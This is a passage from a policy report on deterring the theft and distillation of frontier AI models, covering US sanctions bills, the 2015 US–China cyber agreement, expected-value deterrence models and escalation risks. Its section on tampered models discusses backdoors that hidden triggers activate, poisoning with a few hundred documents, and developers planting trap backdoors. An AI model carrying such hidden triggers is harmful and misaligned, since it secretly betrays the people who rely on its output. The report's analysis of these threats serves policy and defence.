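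The rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they have distilled anything, so it doesn't really punish theft. Paul Triolo of the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge told VOA that Moonshot and Alibaba rely more on overseas data centres than other Chinese developers do. The rule will therefore hurt them more than a competitor that distils just as much using data centres in China. It could still become a deterrent if the Commerce Department, which reviews licence requests case by case, refused them for companies that keep distilling. The policy institute IAPS argued in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that policy should connect distillation more closely with access to advanced chips.

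Diplomatic warnings are the easiest penalty to impose. On 24 April 2026, according to Just Security, the State Department reportedly told its diplomats to warn foreign governments about extraction by DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and sent Beijing a formal message. A warning does little damage by itself. It can prepare allies to act against resellers and proxy networks in their own countries, but if a government keeps issuing warnings and never acts, its opponents learn to ignore them.

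A government can also respond with a cyber operation. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, a private Russian company that had spread propaganda in the United States. A similar operation could interrupt a distiller's network of accounts, though probably not for long. It could not recover stolen weights that the thief had copied to a disconnected machine. It would also expose access that the responding government's intelligence services might have wanted to keep. The legal basis is also weak, because international law permits countermeasures only in response to a wrongful act by a state, and a company may have acted alone.

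### Why a threat that can be withdrawn gives more leverage

H.R. 8283, as introduced, provides that the president "may" block a distiller's property. Just Security argues that this discretion gives the United States its leverage. The president can delay sanctions, make them depend on what the company does next, or trade them for concessions in talks with Beijing. If he had to sanction every company that had ever distilled an American model, those companies would have nothing to gain by stopping.

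A company's incentive to stop is the penalty it expects if it continues minus the penalty it expects if it stops. Suppose sanctions would cost a company $1 billion. The probabilities below are invented.

| Policy | Chance of sanctions if the company continues | Chance if it stops | Expected loss avoided by stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sanctions for past conduct | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Optional sanctions that the government seldom uses | 10% | 0% | $100m |
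| Optional sanctions that the company takes seriously | 60% | 5% | $550m |
| Automatic sanctions for new conduct only | 90% | 5% | $850m |

If distillation is worth $300 million to the company, the company stops distilling under the last two policies and continues under the others. The harshest policy does not change its behaviour, though it might deter other companies that have not yet started.

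The bottom row is a problem for Just Security's argument, because an automatic penalty can work better than a discretionary one if it applies only to the company's future conduct. The fault in the top row is that the company can no longer escape the penalty, and discretion is only one way to fix that. If sanctions are discretionary, a company may also expect the president to trade them away for soybean purchases or a successful summit. Just Security concedes that the long history of disappointing American responses to Chinese theft is a fair warning. But an automatic rule would require the government to act on evidence that, in this field, may be poor.

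The Entity List is awkward to use as a bargaining chip. Officials can add a company by majority vote but need a unanimous vote to remove one, so a company may doubt that good behaviour would get it off the list. H.R. 8283, as introduced, would address part of this problem by requiring a vote on listing companies that carried out attacks after the government finished its first assessment. A company that stopped before then would avoid that vote. The president's power to block property would also cover earlier attacks.

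### What the United States did in 2026

By early December, the United States had apparently brought no charges and imposed no listings or blocking sanctions specifically for distillation. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no such listings as of October. The November measures concerned chips.

| Date | American action | Effect on the accused developers |
|---|---|---|
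| 22 April | House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced H.R. 8283 | None unless it becomes law |
| 23 April | White House issued memorandum NSTM-4 | No penalty; agencies to share information and explore options |
| 21–22 July | Treasury secretary threatened sanctions | Threat only |
| 19 November | Commerce rule on overseas computing took effect | Limits rented computing for Chinese companies in general |
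| 20 November | Two House committees published a joint report | Recommendations only |
| 23 November | Commerce listed Megaspeed and six other companies | None directly; a case about chips |

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill a week after its introduction. Besides the public list and the sanctions, the bill would require the State Department to assess who is distilling American models and how, and let developers report attacks confidentially. It defines an attack broadly enough to include breaking a developer's rule against training on its model's answers, even if the user gave his real name and paid his bill. SUN MEDIA reports a proposal to require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction. Fedasiuk also wants to punish industrial-scale fraud but not distillation as such, and he thinks Washington already has the legal powers to do so. A fraud test would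 be fairer and easier to apply. Investigators can check account records for false names and stolen cards, whereas under the bill they may have to infer the purpose of a user's questions from their number, pattern and timing.

The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) estimated that the bill would cost agencies $35 million through 2031 and add work equivalent to five full-time employees. The office expected it to affect very few additional people and companies. These estimates don't suggest a large enforcement campaign, though a small one may be enough, since a handful of developers account for most of the alleged distillation.

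The bill seems to have gone no further than the committee. On 15 November, Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it. Its best chance this year was to become part of the annual defence bill, but Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, don't mention it among the chip measures that lawmakers were trying to attach. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, lawmakers will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress, where Democrats will have majorities in both houses.

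In the memorandum NSTM-4, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused foreign entities "principally based in China" of deliberate, industrial-scale distillation, according to AP's *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese companies 'exploiting' AI models* (2026). He addressed the memorandum to the heads of government departments (Digital Policy Alert, *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum*, 2026) and named no companies (Defense One, 2026). It committed the administration to "explore" ways to hold foreign actors accountable. The Next Web pointed out that it came three weeks before a planned summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping. That would have been a good moment to use a threat, but American agencies were still making the same accusations in September.

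Bessent's threat was more specific. On 22 July he wrote that sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table" when covert, industrial-scale distillation crossed the line into theft of intellectual property (Güldoğan, 2026, *US says Chinese companies could face sanctions for AI intellectual property theft*). He did not say where that line was. Kratsios had already accused Moonshot by name of copying Anthropic's Fable model. More than four months later, Moonshot had apparently not been sanctioned, so other Chinese developers could reasonably have lowered their estimate of q.

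The Commerce Department's records may have lowered it further. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the department had approved almost 880,000 American chips for Chinese buyers, including 75,000 for Alibaba. None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later halted its H200 shipments to China. Anthropic did not publicly accuse Alibaba until September, so the approval was not a reward for known distillation. But the United States could have withheld those 75,000 chips, about a hundred times as many as the November rule lets a Chinese company rent in one data centre without a licence.

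Officials disagreed about that rule too. The Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, took the unusual step of announcing in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. In *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale took this wording as a sign of a split within the government and also questioned the department's legal authority. The bureau had previously advised that export rules didn't cover providing computing power as a service, and had asked Congress for a law to change that. A data centre operator that loses business because of the rule might therefore challenge it in court.

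The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Some existing operators have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, so the full effect on Chinese developers will not be visible for some time.

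The House committees' joint report devoted one of its five groups of recommendations to penalizing illicit extraction. The committees also wanted to ban Chinese models from federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure, Yeni Şafak reports. Such a ban might protect the government's data, but it would only weakly punish a developer that earns nothing from most of the people who download its free models.

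### China's threatened response and the objections at home

China's Commerce Ministry answered Bessent on 27 July, saying it would take "all necessary measures" against any American action that substantially harmed China's interests, according to China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026). The ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemony" and a double standard, and repeated its threat in September.

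China didn't specify the measures, but its response to an earlier US rule suggests what it could do. In September 2025, the Commerce Department extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on the Entity List. Less than two weeks later, China announced much wider controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, motors and chipmaking equipment. After Trump and Xi met that October, each side suspended its measures for a year. H.R. 8283 applies the same 50 per cent ownership test to a distiller's affiliates, so it could lead to a similar dispute.

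The threat of Chinese retaliation weakens deterrence. American officials who expect to lose supplies of rare earths will be less willing to punish a distiller, and the distiller knows this. A listing that costs Moonshot a few hundred million dollars could cost American manufacturers more. But China's exporters lose customers when it withholds supplies, so it can't retaliate over every small penalty.

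American cloud companies worry about complying with a listing. They would have to check whether a customer belonged to a banned developer or one of its affiliates, but they sell computing power and access to models through resellers, who may not reveal their own customers. Just Security supports sanctions but accepts industry groups' objections to these burdens as legitimate, and recommends licences and transition periods to limit the disruption. The Congressional Budget Office expected the bill to cost the private sector well under $214 million a year, because it expected few companies to face sanctions. That estimate may be too low if one of those companies is Alibaba, which has far more business partners than a start-up like Moonshot.

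Nearly 200 American start-ups have urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to a Chinese ministry. The start-ups benefit from free models, just as Anthropic and OpenAI would benefit from weaker competitors.

### The 2014 charges and the 2015 agreement

The best earlier test of punishment began on 19 May 2014, when the US Justice Department announced charges against the five officers of Unit 61398. Prosecutors accused them of hacking a steelworkers' union and five American companies, including Westinghouse, US Steel and Alcoa. They alleged that some of the stolen information would have helped Chinese competitors or state-owned firms. China called the charges fabricated and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. None of the officers has appeared in an American court.

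In April 2015, President Obama broadened the threat by signing an order that allowed sanctions against people and companies that carried out or profited from serious cyberattacks. In late August, less than a month before Xi's state visit, the *Washington Post* reported that officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. China sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington for talks. On 25 September, Obama and Xi announced their agreement on commercial cyber theft, and Obama didn't impose the sanctions.

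This sequence fits the argument for a threat that can be withdrawn. Obama could offer Xi a visit without sanctions, and the fixed date gave both governments a reason to settle. The threat probably helped to produce a promise, but that doesn't establish whether China kept it.

FireEye, an American security company, published the best-known evidence in June 2016 in *Red Line Drawn*. It counted 262 network intrusions since early 2013 by 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or serving Chinese state interests. More than 60 intrusions were active in February 2013, but fewer than ten were active by May 2016.

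But FireEye dated the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the agreement. The agreement can't have started the decline, though it may have prolonged it. The indictment came at about the right time, but so did other changes. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and tightening control over officers who might have been hacking for private profit. Security companies were also exposing Chinese operations, beginning with Mandiant's detailed report on Unit 61398 in February 2013. FireEye suggested that military reform, public exposure and American government action had all contributed.

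The hackers may also have become harder to detect. FireEye could count only the intrusions it found or heard about. Suppose it found half of all intrusions in 2013 but only a sixth in 2016, because the attackers had become more careful. Sixty detected intrusions at the start would then mean 120 real ones, and ten at the end would mean 60, so the real number would have fallen by half while the detected number fell by five-sixths. Some change of this kind is likely, since exposure gives attackers a reason to hide better, but nobody knows how large it was.

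Theft of commercial secrets did not stop. FireEye found 13 China-based groups breaking into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In March 2018, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still hacking American companies for commercial secrets. That November, Rob Joyce, a senior National Security Agency official, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the 2015 agreement. In December, prosecutors charged two men who they said had worked with China's Ministry of State Security to steal from companies in many countries, partly by breaking into the firms that ran those companies' computer systems. American officials said the theft violated the agreement. China denied the accusation.

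The pause in theft may have been less complete than American officials often suggest when they say that the theft resumed. Prosecutors say the campaign against computer-service firms began in 2014 and continued through the years of the supposed lull. A plausible reading is that the army did less commercial hacking and the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were generally more careful, did more. Trade relations also worsened after 2017, which gave Beijing less reason to keep the promise. On this reading, American pressure brought a real but partial reduction that lasted two or three years at most, and the charges and threatened sanctions deserve some unknown share of the credit.

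Even a temporary reduction could be valuable for AI. If a stolen model is useful for only four to eight months before open models catch up, a two-year lull would protect several generations of models. Siebens and Pytlak's Stimson Center review suggests a suitable way to judge such a result by comparing cyber deterrence with law enforcement, which has to continue indefinitely. They see the many everyday intrusions as evidence that governments have failed to deter them or have never consistently tried. The 2014 and 2015 cases support the view that consistency matters, because the pressure on Beijing was strongest just before a summit and then faded. But no government kept up the pressure long enough to show whether a steady effort would have worked.

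The wording of the 2015 agreement also leaves a large gap for AI, because it covers only theft intended to give "competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". A Chinese intelligence service that stole a model's weights for military hacking could argue that it had broken no promise, and American spies would want the same freedom. If the service later passed the weights to a Chinese company, American investigators would have to show that the service had planned to do so when it stole them.

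## Whether high value attracts or deters, and which adversaries

A thief gains more from stealing a more valuable model, but the owner's government also has more reason to retaliate. Rising value could therefore attract thieves or deter them, depending on how quickly the expected penalty rises with it.

The rule p × V > C + q × L has so far treated the penalty, L, as a fixed sum. Suppose instead that it has a fixed part, L0, and a part that grows with the model's value, so that L = L0 + k × V. Here k is the extra penalty the thief expects for each extra dollar the model is worth to him. Theft then pays when

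(p − q × k) × V > C + q × L0

Each extra dollar of value adds p dollars to the thief's average gain and q × k dollars to the average punishment. If q × k is at least as large as p, theft is never worthwhile, but if it is smaller, a high enough value always makes theft worthwhile. In the earlier example p was 0.2 and q was 0.3, so to deter theft at every value, the penalty would have to rise by at least two-thirds of any rise in value (0.2 ÷ 0.3). The table keeps that example's $20 million operating cost and uses its $50 million penalty as the fixed part of the penalty.

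| Extra penalty per extra dollar of value (k) | Value above which theft pays |
|---|---|
| None | $175m |
| 30 cents | $318m |
| 50 cents | $700m |
| 60 cents | $1.75bn |
| 67 cents or more | Never |

A penalty that rises too slowly with a model's value to deter every theft still protects moderately valuable models. With better defences, the same penalty would protect more valuable ones too. If developers halved p to 0.1, the penalty would need to rise by only a third of any rise in value. But if p stayed at 0.2 and the thief put the chance of punishment at 5 per cent, the penalty would have to rise by $4 for every extra dollar of value.

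Like the basic rule, this extension is this report's own simplification, and nobody has measured k. Its biggest omission is a limit on the penalty, since a government can't take away more than the thief has. If the worst available penalty would cost the thief $1 billion, theft is worthwhile once the gain exceeds $1.6 billion, however steeply the penalty rises before reaching its limit. The extension also ties the penalty to the thief's gain, though the victim is more likely to base it on its own loss. It keeps p, q and C fixed, although a developer would probably guard a more valuable model better and a thief would probably spend more to steal it.

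For espionage, k is probably low, because governments that spy are reluctant to punish spying harshly. Siebens and Pytlak observe that attackers design most hostile cyber operations to avoid triggering retaliation, and quietly copying a file fits that description.

The limited evidence suggests that high value attracts adversaries. In February 2026, Google said it had not seen advanced persistent threat groups (skilled, usually state-backed hackers) directly attack frontier models. In September, it said that spies and extortion gangs had increasingly targeted proprietary AI research and models between April and June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns*. The two statements aren't fully comparable, because the September one also covers hospitals and military research institutions. Google may also have become better at detecting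 such activity. Still, neither statement suggests that rising value has deterred thieves.

### What each adversary wants and could lose

Tulsi Gabbard (2026), then the US director of national intelligence, told the Senate Intelligence Committee in March that China and Russia posed the most persistent and active cyber threats. She also named North Korea, Iran and ransomware gangs. Her statement covered hacking and AI but did not mention the theft of AI models, so the comparison below is partly inferred from how these groups behave elsewhere.

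| Adversary | Likely reason to steal a model | Ability to steal and use it | What it could still lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Catching up in AI, espionage | High, but short of advanced chips | Trade, chips and rented computing |
| Russia | Espionage and hacking | Skilled hackers, few chips | Less, after years of sanctions |
| North Korea | Money | Skilled hackers, could run a few copies | Little, except Chinese support |
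| Iran | Hacking during conflict | Lower, and weakened by war | Little that sanctions can reach |
| Criminals | Ransom or resale | Enough against weak defences | Money and freedom, if police can reach them |

China has the strongest motive and could make the most use of a stolen model. Gabbard called it the most capable competitor in AI and said it aimed to displace the United States as leader by 2030. CrowdStrike, which sells protection against hackers, tied Chinese targeting of technology firms to Beijing's push for self-sufficiency, according to eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP*. Google's September findings included a campaign by UNC6508, its name for a Chinese state group, against AI research at North American universities and at medical and military institutions. Beijing denies such allegations.

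But China also has good substitutes. Its hackers can run capable Chinese open-weight models without the safeguards built into closed American ones, as Infosecurity Magazine's *How AI Is Transforming China's Nation-State Hacking Operations* points out. On 4 December the New York Times reported that American officials suspected China-linked hackers of using an AI tool, Artex, to breach several US agencies, including sensitive CIA and FBI networks. The Reuters summary in Khaleej Times' *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) mentions no stolen model. If such hackers can already breach these networks, only a much better model would be worth a difficult theft.

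Russia has very skilled hackers but a smaller AI industry to use a stolen model. In late 2023, a group that Microsoft calls Midnight Blizzard, and that the US government links to Russia's foreign intelligence service, broke into the email accounts of senior Microsoft staff. It later reached some of the company's source code. Microsoft said the hackers had first looked for information about the group itself. They apparently wanted ordinary intelligence, even though Microsoft is one of the world's biggest investors in AI. Russia's priorities may have changed since, and the sanctions that followed its invasion of Ukraine already include many of the penalties that might deter it.

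Even a poor country such as North Korea could gain from stealing a model. Gabbard said the country's cryptocurrency thefts probably brought in $2 billion in 2025 and helped to fund its weapons programmes. If a stolen model raised those takings by a tenth for six months, until an equally good open model appeared, it would be worth $100 million. With the example's costs and chances, a thief with nothing more to lose would break even at that value ($20 million ÷ 0.2), while one who faces the fixed penalty would need a model worth $175 million.

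North Korea also gains access without hacking, by placing workers with false identities in remote jobs at foreign companies. In June 2025 the US Justice Department said that one such scheme had given someone overseas access to technical files at a Californian defence contractor that makes AI-powered equipment. More sanctions would probably do little to stop this. Pressure through China, which Gabbard described as North Korea's most important trading partner and benefactor, might do more. But China would be a poor enforcer if it wanted to buy what North Korea had stolen.

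Iran was in active conflict with the United States when Gabbard testified, so it had little reason to fear more sanctions. The war had also weakened it. Its hackers may not need a stolen model, because a commercial chatbot is good enough for writing deceptive emails. Google found an Iran-linked group using AI to research targets and invent plausible reasons for contacting them, according to TechInformed's *Google disrupts Gemini model extraction attempts*. Groups linked to China, Russia and North Korea also used Gemini and other AI tools.

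Criminal gangs already steal AI assets, though probably not frontier ones. SecurityBrief US reports that Google cited thefts of proprietary models, prompts, source code and research from organisations in healthcare, government, media and technology. There is no public case of a gang selling a frontier model to a state, but governments buy stolen data. In March 2025 American prosecutors charged employees of i-Soon, a Chinese hacking contractor, alleging that the company sometimes broke into networks on its own initiative and offered the data to Chinese security agencies. It allegedly charged $10,000 to $75,000 for each email account it hacked.

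Buying a stolen model from a criminal gang would suit a state well, because the state pays only if the theft succeeds, and investigators who trace the intrusion find the gang rather than the state. To deter such a deal, the victim's government has to frighten gang members who may live beyond the reach of its police, or prove that a foreign agency paid them.

### When the thief rents his computers from abroad

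Entanglement can deter theft if the thief depends on something the victim's government can cut off. Moonshot depends on computing power it rents overseas, while North Korea has no comparable contracts to lose. One person familiar with Moonshot's operations estimated that the new American restrictions could delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, until around the middle of 2027, according to the Reuters report in The Business Times. Other Chinese developers are exposed too, because the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, by the estimate in 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*.

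Dependence gives a company more to lose, which raises L but not q, and Moonshot's record suggests that this isn't enough to deter it. If Anthropic's allegations are right, Moonshot distilled Claude on a large scale in 2026 even though it relied on computing power that Washington could restrict. Perhaps it expected nobody to connect its access to chips with its conduct.

The threat also loses its force once the government carries it out. Moonshot has reportedly scrapped a $150 million deal for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. It is looking for computing power in Europe and plans to ask Chinese chipmakers whether it could train on their processors. If Moonshot can train on Chinese chips, the government will have less to threaten it with.

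Entanglement deters an intelligence service even less. If Chinese spies stole a model and the United States responded by cutting off Moonshot, the spies would still have the model. Their superiors might care about the damage to Chinese industry, but only if someone with authority over both the spies and the economy weighed that damage against the value of the model.

### Fear of a tampered model

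A thief who suspected that someone had secretly altered the model, for example by adding a backdoor, might also hold back. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that only a particular phrase or situation triggers. A stolen coding model might write secure software in every test but insert flaws when it detected the thief's own systems.

This fear has some technical basis. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, consider basic backdoors already feasible, citing research in which only 250 malicious documents were enough to plant them in models of up to 13 billion parameters. They think current AI is not capable of scheming persistently for a hidden master. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that some backdoors survive later safety training and that there is no standard way to check a model's integrity across platforms. A thief would therefore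 struggle to prove that a stolen model had no backdoors. Banerjee and Aarne, however, are concerned about foreign states tampering with American models, not about American developers setting traps for thieves.

In the example, a thief who got a working model three months before its open equivalent expected it to be worth $300 million. Suppose he thinks there is a one-in-five chance that it contains a backdoor that would cost him $500 million. The model is then worth $140 million to him on average (0.8 × $300 million − 0.2 × $500 million). His expected gain falls from $60 million to $28 million, which is less than the $35 million he expects to lose in costs and punishment, so on paper this fairly modest suspicion is enough to deter him.

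A developer would find it hard to create that suspicion safely. It serves customers from the same weights that a thief would copy, so a trap in them could harm the customers. A separate decoy file avoids this risk but only works if the thief takes it. The developer would also have to hint that traps exist, and customers would hear the hint too. The thief can limit the danger by running the model on isolated machines or using it only to study the developer's methods.

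There is almost no evidence that fear of tampering deters theft, because no theft of frontier weights has been confirmed and so there is no known thief to study. Distillation offers a weak comparison. If Chinese developers do check for spoiled answers, as the NSA, CISA and FBI allege, suspicion made them more careful but did not stop them.

An older case suggests, but does not establish, that distrust of stolen technology can deter theft. In the early 1980s a KGB officer, Vladimir Vetrov, gave French intelligence thousands of documents about the Soviet effort to steal Western technology. The CIA used them to feed the Soviets flawed designs and parts. Gus Weiss, the White House official who proposed the scheme, later wrote that faulty chips had ended up in Soviet military equipment. Western governments also expelled many of the officers collecting the technology, so any fall in theft could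 have come from the expulsions instead.

### A proposed American deterrence strategy

In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker and colleagues propose that the US government adopt a two-part national strategy to deter other states from stealing or sabotaging American AI assets. A detailed, largely classified framework would guide agencies in responding to different acts, such as the theft of weights, an attack through a supplier or the coercion of an AI company's staff. A short public declaration, based on the framework, would promise consequences but be deliberately vague about them.

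The vagueness lets a president respond to cases that nobody foresaw, and it avoids publishing a list of penalties that a thief could use to decide whether a theft was worth it. But it leaves the thief to guess k, probably from what the United States has done before, which for distillation has mostly been to make threats.

The proposal would also have the government decide in advance how to act when the accused state disputes the evidence. No office is responsible for producing such a strategy. Gekker and colleagues suggest that think tanks and universities start by drafting principles for proportionate responses, listing existing legal powers and studying how each adversary would interpret different threats.

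Private ownership makes the strategy harder to apply. A government usually knows when someone attacks its bases, but it may not know that someone has copied a company's files. OpenAI did not tell the FBI about an intruder who got into its messaging system in 2023. The proposal therefore calls for defining what companies must do and what help they can expect from the government. A promise to punish thieves could also tempt companies to spend less on security, so it would be sensible to make government help depend on a minimum security level.

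The paper warns that naming AI assets as strategic could advertise both their value and their vulnerability. The example shows how this might encourage theft. Suppose a foreign service thinks a model is worth $150 million and expects a $50 million penalty. Its expected gain is $30 million, less than the $35 million in expected costs and punishment, so it leaves the model alone. A public declaration then convinces it that the model is worth $300 million and that the penalty will be $100 million. The theft is now worthwhile despite the doubled penalty, because the expected gain rises to $60 million while expected costs and punishment rise only to $50 million.

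This seems unlikely with China, which already knows that frontier AI matters. In October 2024, a US national security memorandum had already made protecting American AI a top-tier intelligence priority. The supposed weakness of the companies' defences is also public, because newspapers reported their RAND ratings. Anthropic replied that RAND had assessed it without access to its systems, according to Khaleej Times. The warning applies better to a less informed adversary, or to an asset whose importance is not yet obvious, such as a particular supplier or an unpublished method.

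The classified framework would itself be a target, because a thief could learn from it which acts Washington was prepared to punish. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security company Proofpoint found a China-aligned group had been trying since at least April 2025 to steal the passwords of AI policy specialists at American think tanks, universities and law firms. If outside experts help to draft the strategy, as the proposal envisages, some of the drafts may be in those specialists' inboxes.

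Gekker and colleagues rank the strategy first for importance in their tables but write "Importance #10" in its section heading. They don't explain the difference. The published scores support first place, so the heading is probably a mistake.

The deterrence strategy ranked first, but by a small margin and on the judgment of few people. The researchers interviewed five of the 30 people they had invited, and used the interviews to draft a list of possible projects. Fourteen workshop participants, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society, then added to the list and scored the projects for importance. Seven other experts estimated how much effort each project would take. The deterrence strategy scored 46.89, just ahead of sharing intelligence about threats with AI companies, at 46.75, and the experts disagreed about it more than about the average project.

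The scoring method exaggerates small differences. Experts rated each project from 1 to 5, and the researchers converted a 4 into 10 points and a 5 into 100. Experts could skip projects, and the published average and spread imply that only nine scored this one. Four gave it a 5, two a 4, two a 3 and one a 2. If one of those 5s had been a 4, the strategy would have dropped from first to seventh. The scores show that several experienced people consider a deterrence strategy very important, but not that the field ranks it above everything else. The experts scored only the general idea, before individual authors worked out the details.

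Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI companies and governments, and two of them own shares in it. A fourth co-founded Watertight AI, which makes tools for monitoring AI agents. They say these businesses could benefit from some of the recommendations, including those on security testing, audits and standards, but they don't list the deterrence strategy among them. A government sanctions policy would bring a testing company less business than a testing requirement would. RAND asked its reviewers to check whether these interests had influenced the recommendations. The small number of votes is a better reason for caution about the ranking than the authors' commercial interests.

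## How a cyber operation against AI assets could escalate

A government that punishes a theft risks retaliation. Spying can also start a conflict if the victim mistakes it for sabotage. States have so far kept nearly all their cyber operations from leading to armed conflict, but none of the known operations targeted an asset that its owner expected to decide which country would be the most powerful.

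### Why cyber operations have rarely led to war

Brandon Valeriano and his co-authors collect public records of cyber operations between rival states. In *The Dynamics of Cyber Conflict between Rival Antagonists* (2014), he and Ryan Maness found that only 20 of 126 pairs of active rivals used such operations against each other between 2001 and 2011. In *The Myth of the Cyber Offense* (2019), he and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 operations from 2000 to 2016. In 89 cases, about a third, the target responded with its own cyber operation within a year, and 54 of those responses were minor, such as defacing a website. None of the 272 operations is known to have started a war.

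Even if the count of 272 operations includes every secret one, it can't rule out a small risk of war. If each operation had a one-in-200 chance of starting a war, there would still be a 26 per cent chance that none of them did (0.995^272). A one-in-200 risk would be worrying because states carry out these operations all the time.

Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested one possible reason for the restraint in *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019). In survey experiments, they described attacks to members of the American public and varied whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were more reluctant to retaliate with force for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with comparable effects. People apparently judge an attack partly by its means, though a president with a classified briefing may react differently.

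Players in war games are closer to the people who would make the real decisions. Schneider reviewed games held at the US Naval War College between 2011 and 2016 and found that players hesitated to launch cyberattacks before any shooting had started, and seldom escalated in response to cyberattacks on them. In *How Cyber Operations Can Reduce Escalation Pressures* (2024), Jensen, Valeriano and Sam Whitt reported that having a cyber option in an experimental game could make players less inclined to choose a more severe one.

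*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), by Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer, describes a larger game in which 580 players faced a crisis between nuclear-armed states. Some teams had secret access to the enemy's nuclear command systems, and some learned that their own systems were vulnerable. The greater danger came from teams that were overconfident about their secret access and therefore fought more aggressively. Fear of being vulnerable did not drive teams to use nuclear weapons early. If the result carries over to AI, a rival who is sure he can disable a vulnerable model may be more dangerous than its owner.

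Governments have used military force against hackers, but in conflicts that were already under way. An American drone strike killed Junaid Hussain, a hacker for Islamic State, in Syria in 2015. In May 2019, during several days of rocket fire and air strikes, Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas hackers.

*Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (2019), by Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, offers four explanations for the general restraint. A government may not have access to a suitable target when it wants to hit back through a network. Even with access, the effects are uncertain and often small. Using the access may also reveal it, so an intelligence service may prefer to keep it. Finally, cyber operations seldom do enough damage to justify a military response.

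The first three explanations apply to AI companies about as well as to other targets. The fourth is less certain to apply, because a government could see the loss of its lead in AI as serious damage even if nothing had broken. The nearest precedent is Stuxnet, the program that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz around 2010 and that press reports attributed to the United States and Israel. Iran cared a great deal about the plant but didn't go to war over Stuxnet, though American officials later blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on American banks and on the Saudi oil company Aramco. Iran was much weaker than the countries it suspected, so its restraint is poor evidence of how the United States or China would react.

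In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue that the reassuring record of cyber operations depends on the circumstances in which states carried them out. They accept that cyber operations can release pressure in fairly calm times. In June 2019, for example, after Iran shot down an American drone, Donald Trump called off air strikes and US Cyber Command reportedly attacked Iranian computer systems instead. Healey and Jervis argue that the same capabilities become destabilising in an acute crisis, because each side has a reason to use its access before losing it and is more likely to interpret an intrusion as the start of an attack.

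A state that interprets a cyber operation as preparation for a military attack is sometimes right. Russian hackers disabled thousands of satellite modems about an hour before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Most data on restraint in cyber conflict come from calmer periods, so they are a better guide to a theft of model weights during an ordinary trade dispute than to one during a crisis over Taiwan.

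### When spying looks like preparation for sabotage

Ben Buchanan explained in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017) why even a defensive intrusion can frighten its target. Gaining access to a network takes time, so a government that wants the option of attacking one has to break in long before any attack. It also has to break in if it only wants to know whether its rival is planning an attack. A target that discovers the intrusion can't easily tell which purpose it serves, and may break into the intruder's networks for its own protection. The first government then faces the same uncertainty.

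Spying is especially hard to distinguish from preparation for sabotage at AI companies, because a spy who wants to know how good a rival's next model will be has to get close to the systems where a saboteur would tamper with it. Borghard and Lonergan's first point makes this worse, because a government that wanted to be able to retaliate against a rival's AI developers would need to get into their networks in advance.

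Suppose a company finds an intruder in its training cluster, the linked machines training its next model. From past experience, its security team thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the intruder intends sabotage and a 90 per cent chance that he is spying. The team then sees that he has obtained permission to change training files as well as read them. It believes that saboteurs do this in 80 per cent of cases and that spies do it in 20 per cent, because a spy may want broad permissions to keep his access or conceal the intrusion.

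Out of 100 such intrusions, 10 would be sabotage and 90 would be spying. The sign would appear in 8 of the sabotage cases and 18 of the spying cases, or 26 in all. Finding it therefore raises the probability of sabotage from 10 to about 31 per cent. Spying is still the more likely explanation, even though the sign is four times as common in sabotage as in spying.

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate. During a military crisis, the same team might start by putting the probability of sabotage at 30 per cent. The sign would then appear in 24 cases of sabotage and 14 of spying, which would raise the probability to 63 per cent. The intruder has done nothing different, but the company now thinks he is probably a saboteur. This is one way Healey and Jervis's inversion could happen without anyone behaving irrationally.

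These percentages are invented, and there is no public record of intrusions into training clusters from which to estimate real ones. The calculation also assumes that the intruder's purpose is already settled. He may have orders only to gain access and wait, and his superiors may decide next month whether to copy the model or corrupt it. The company can't learn what they will decide by gathering more evidence about what he has done so far.

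### What the defender can do

| Choice | What the defender gains | How the intruder may interpret it |
|---|---|---|
| Watch him | Evidence of who he is and what he wants | Not at all, unless he notices; he may then suspect a trap or hurry |
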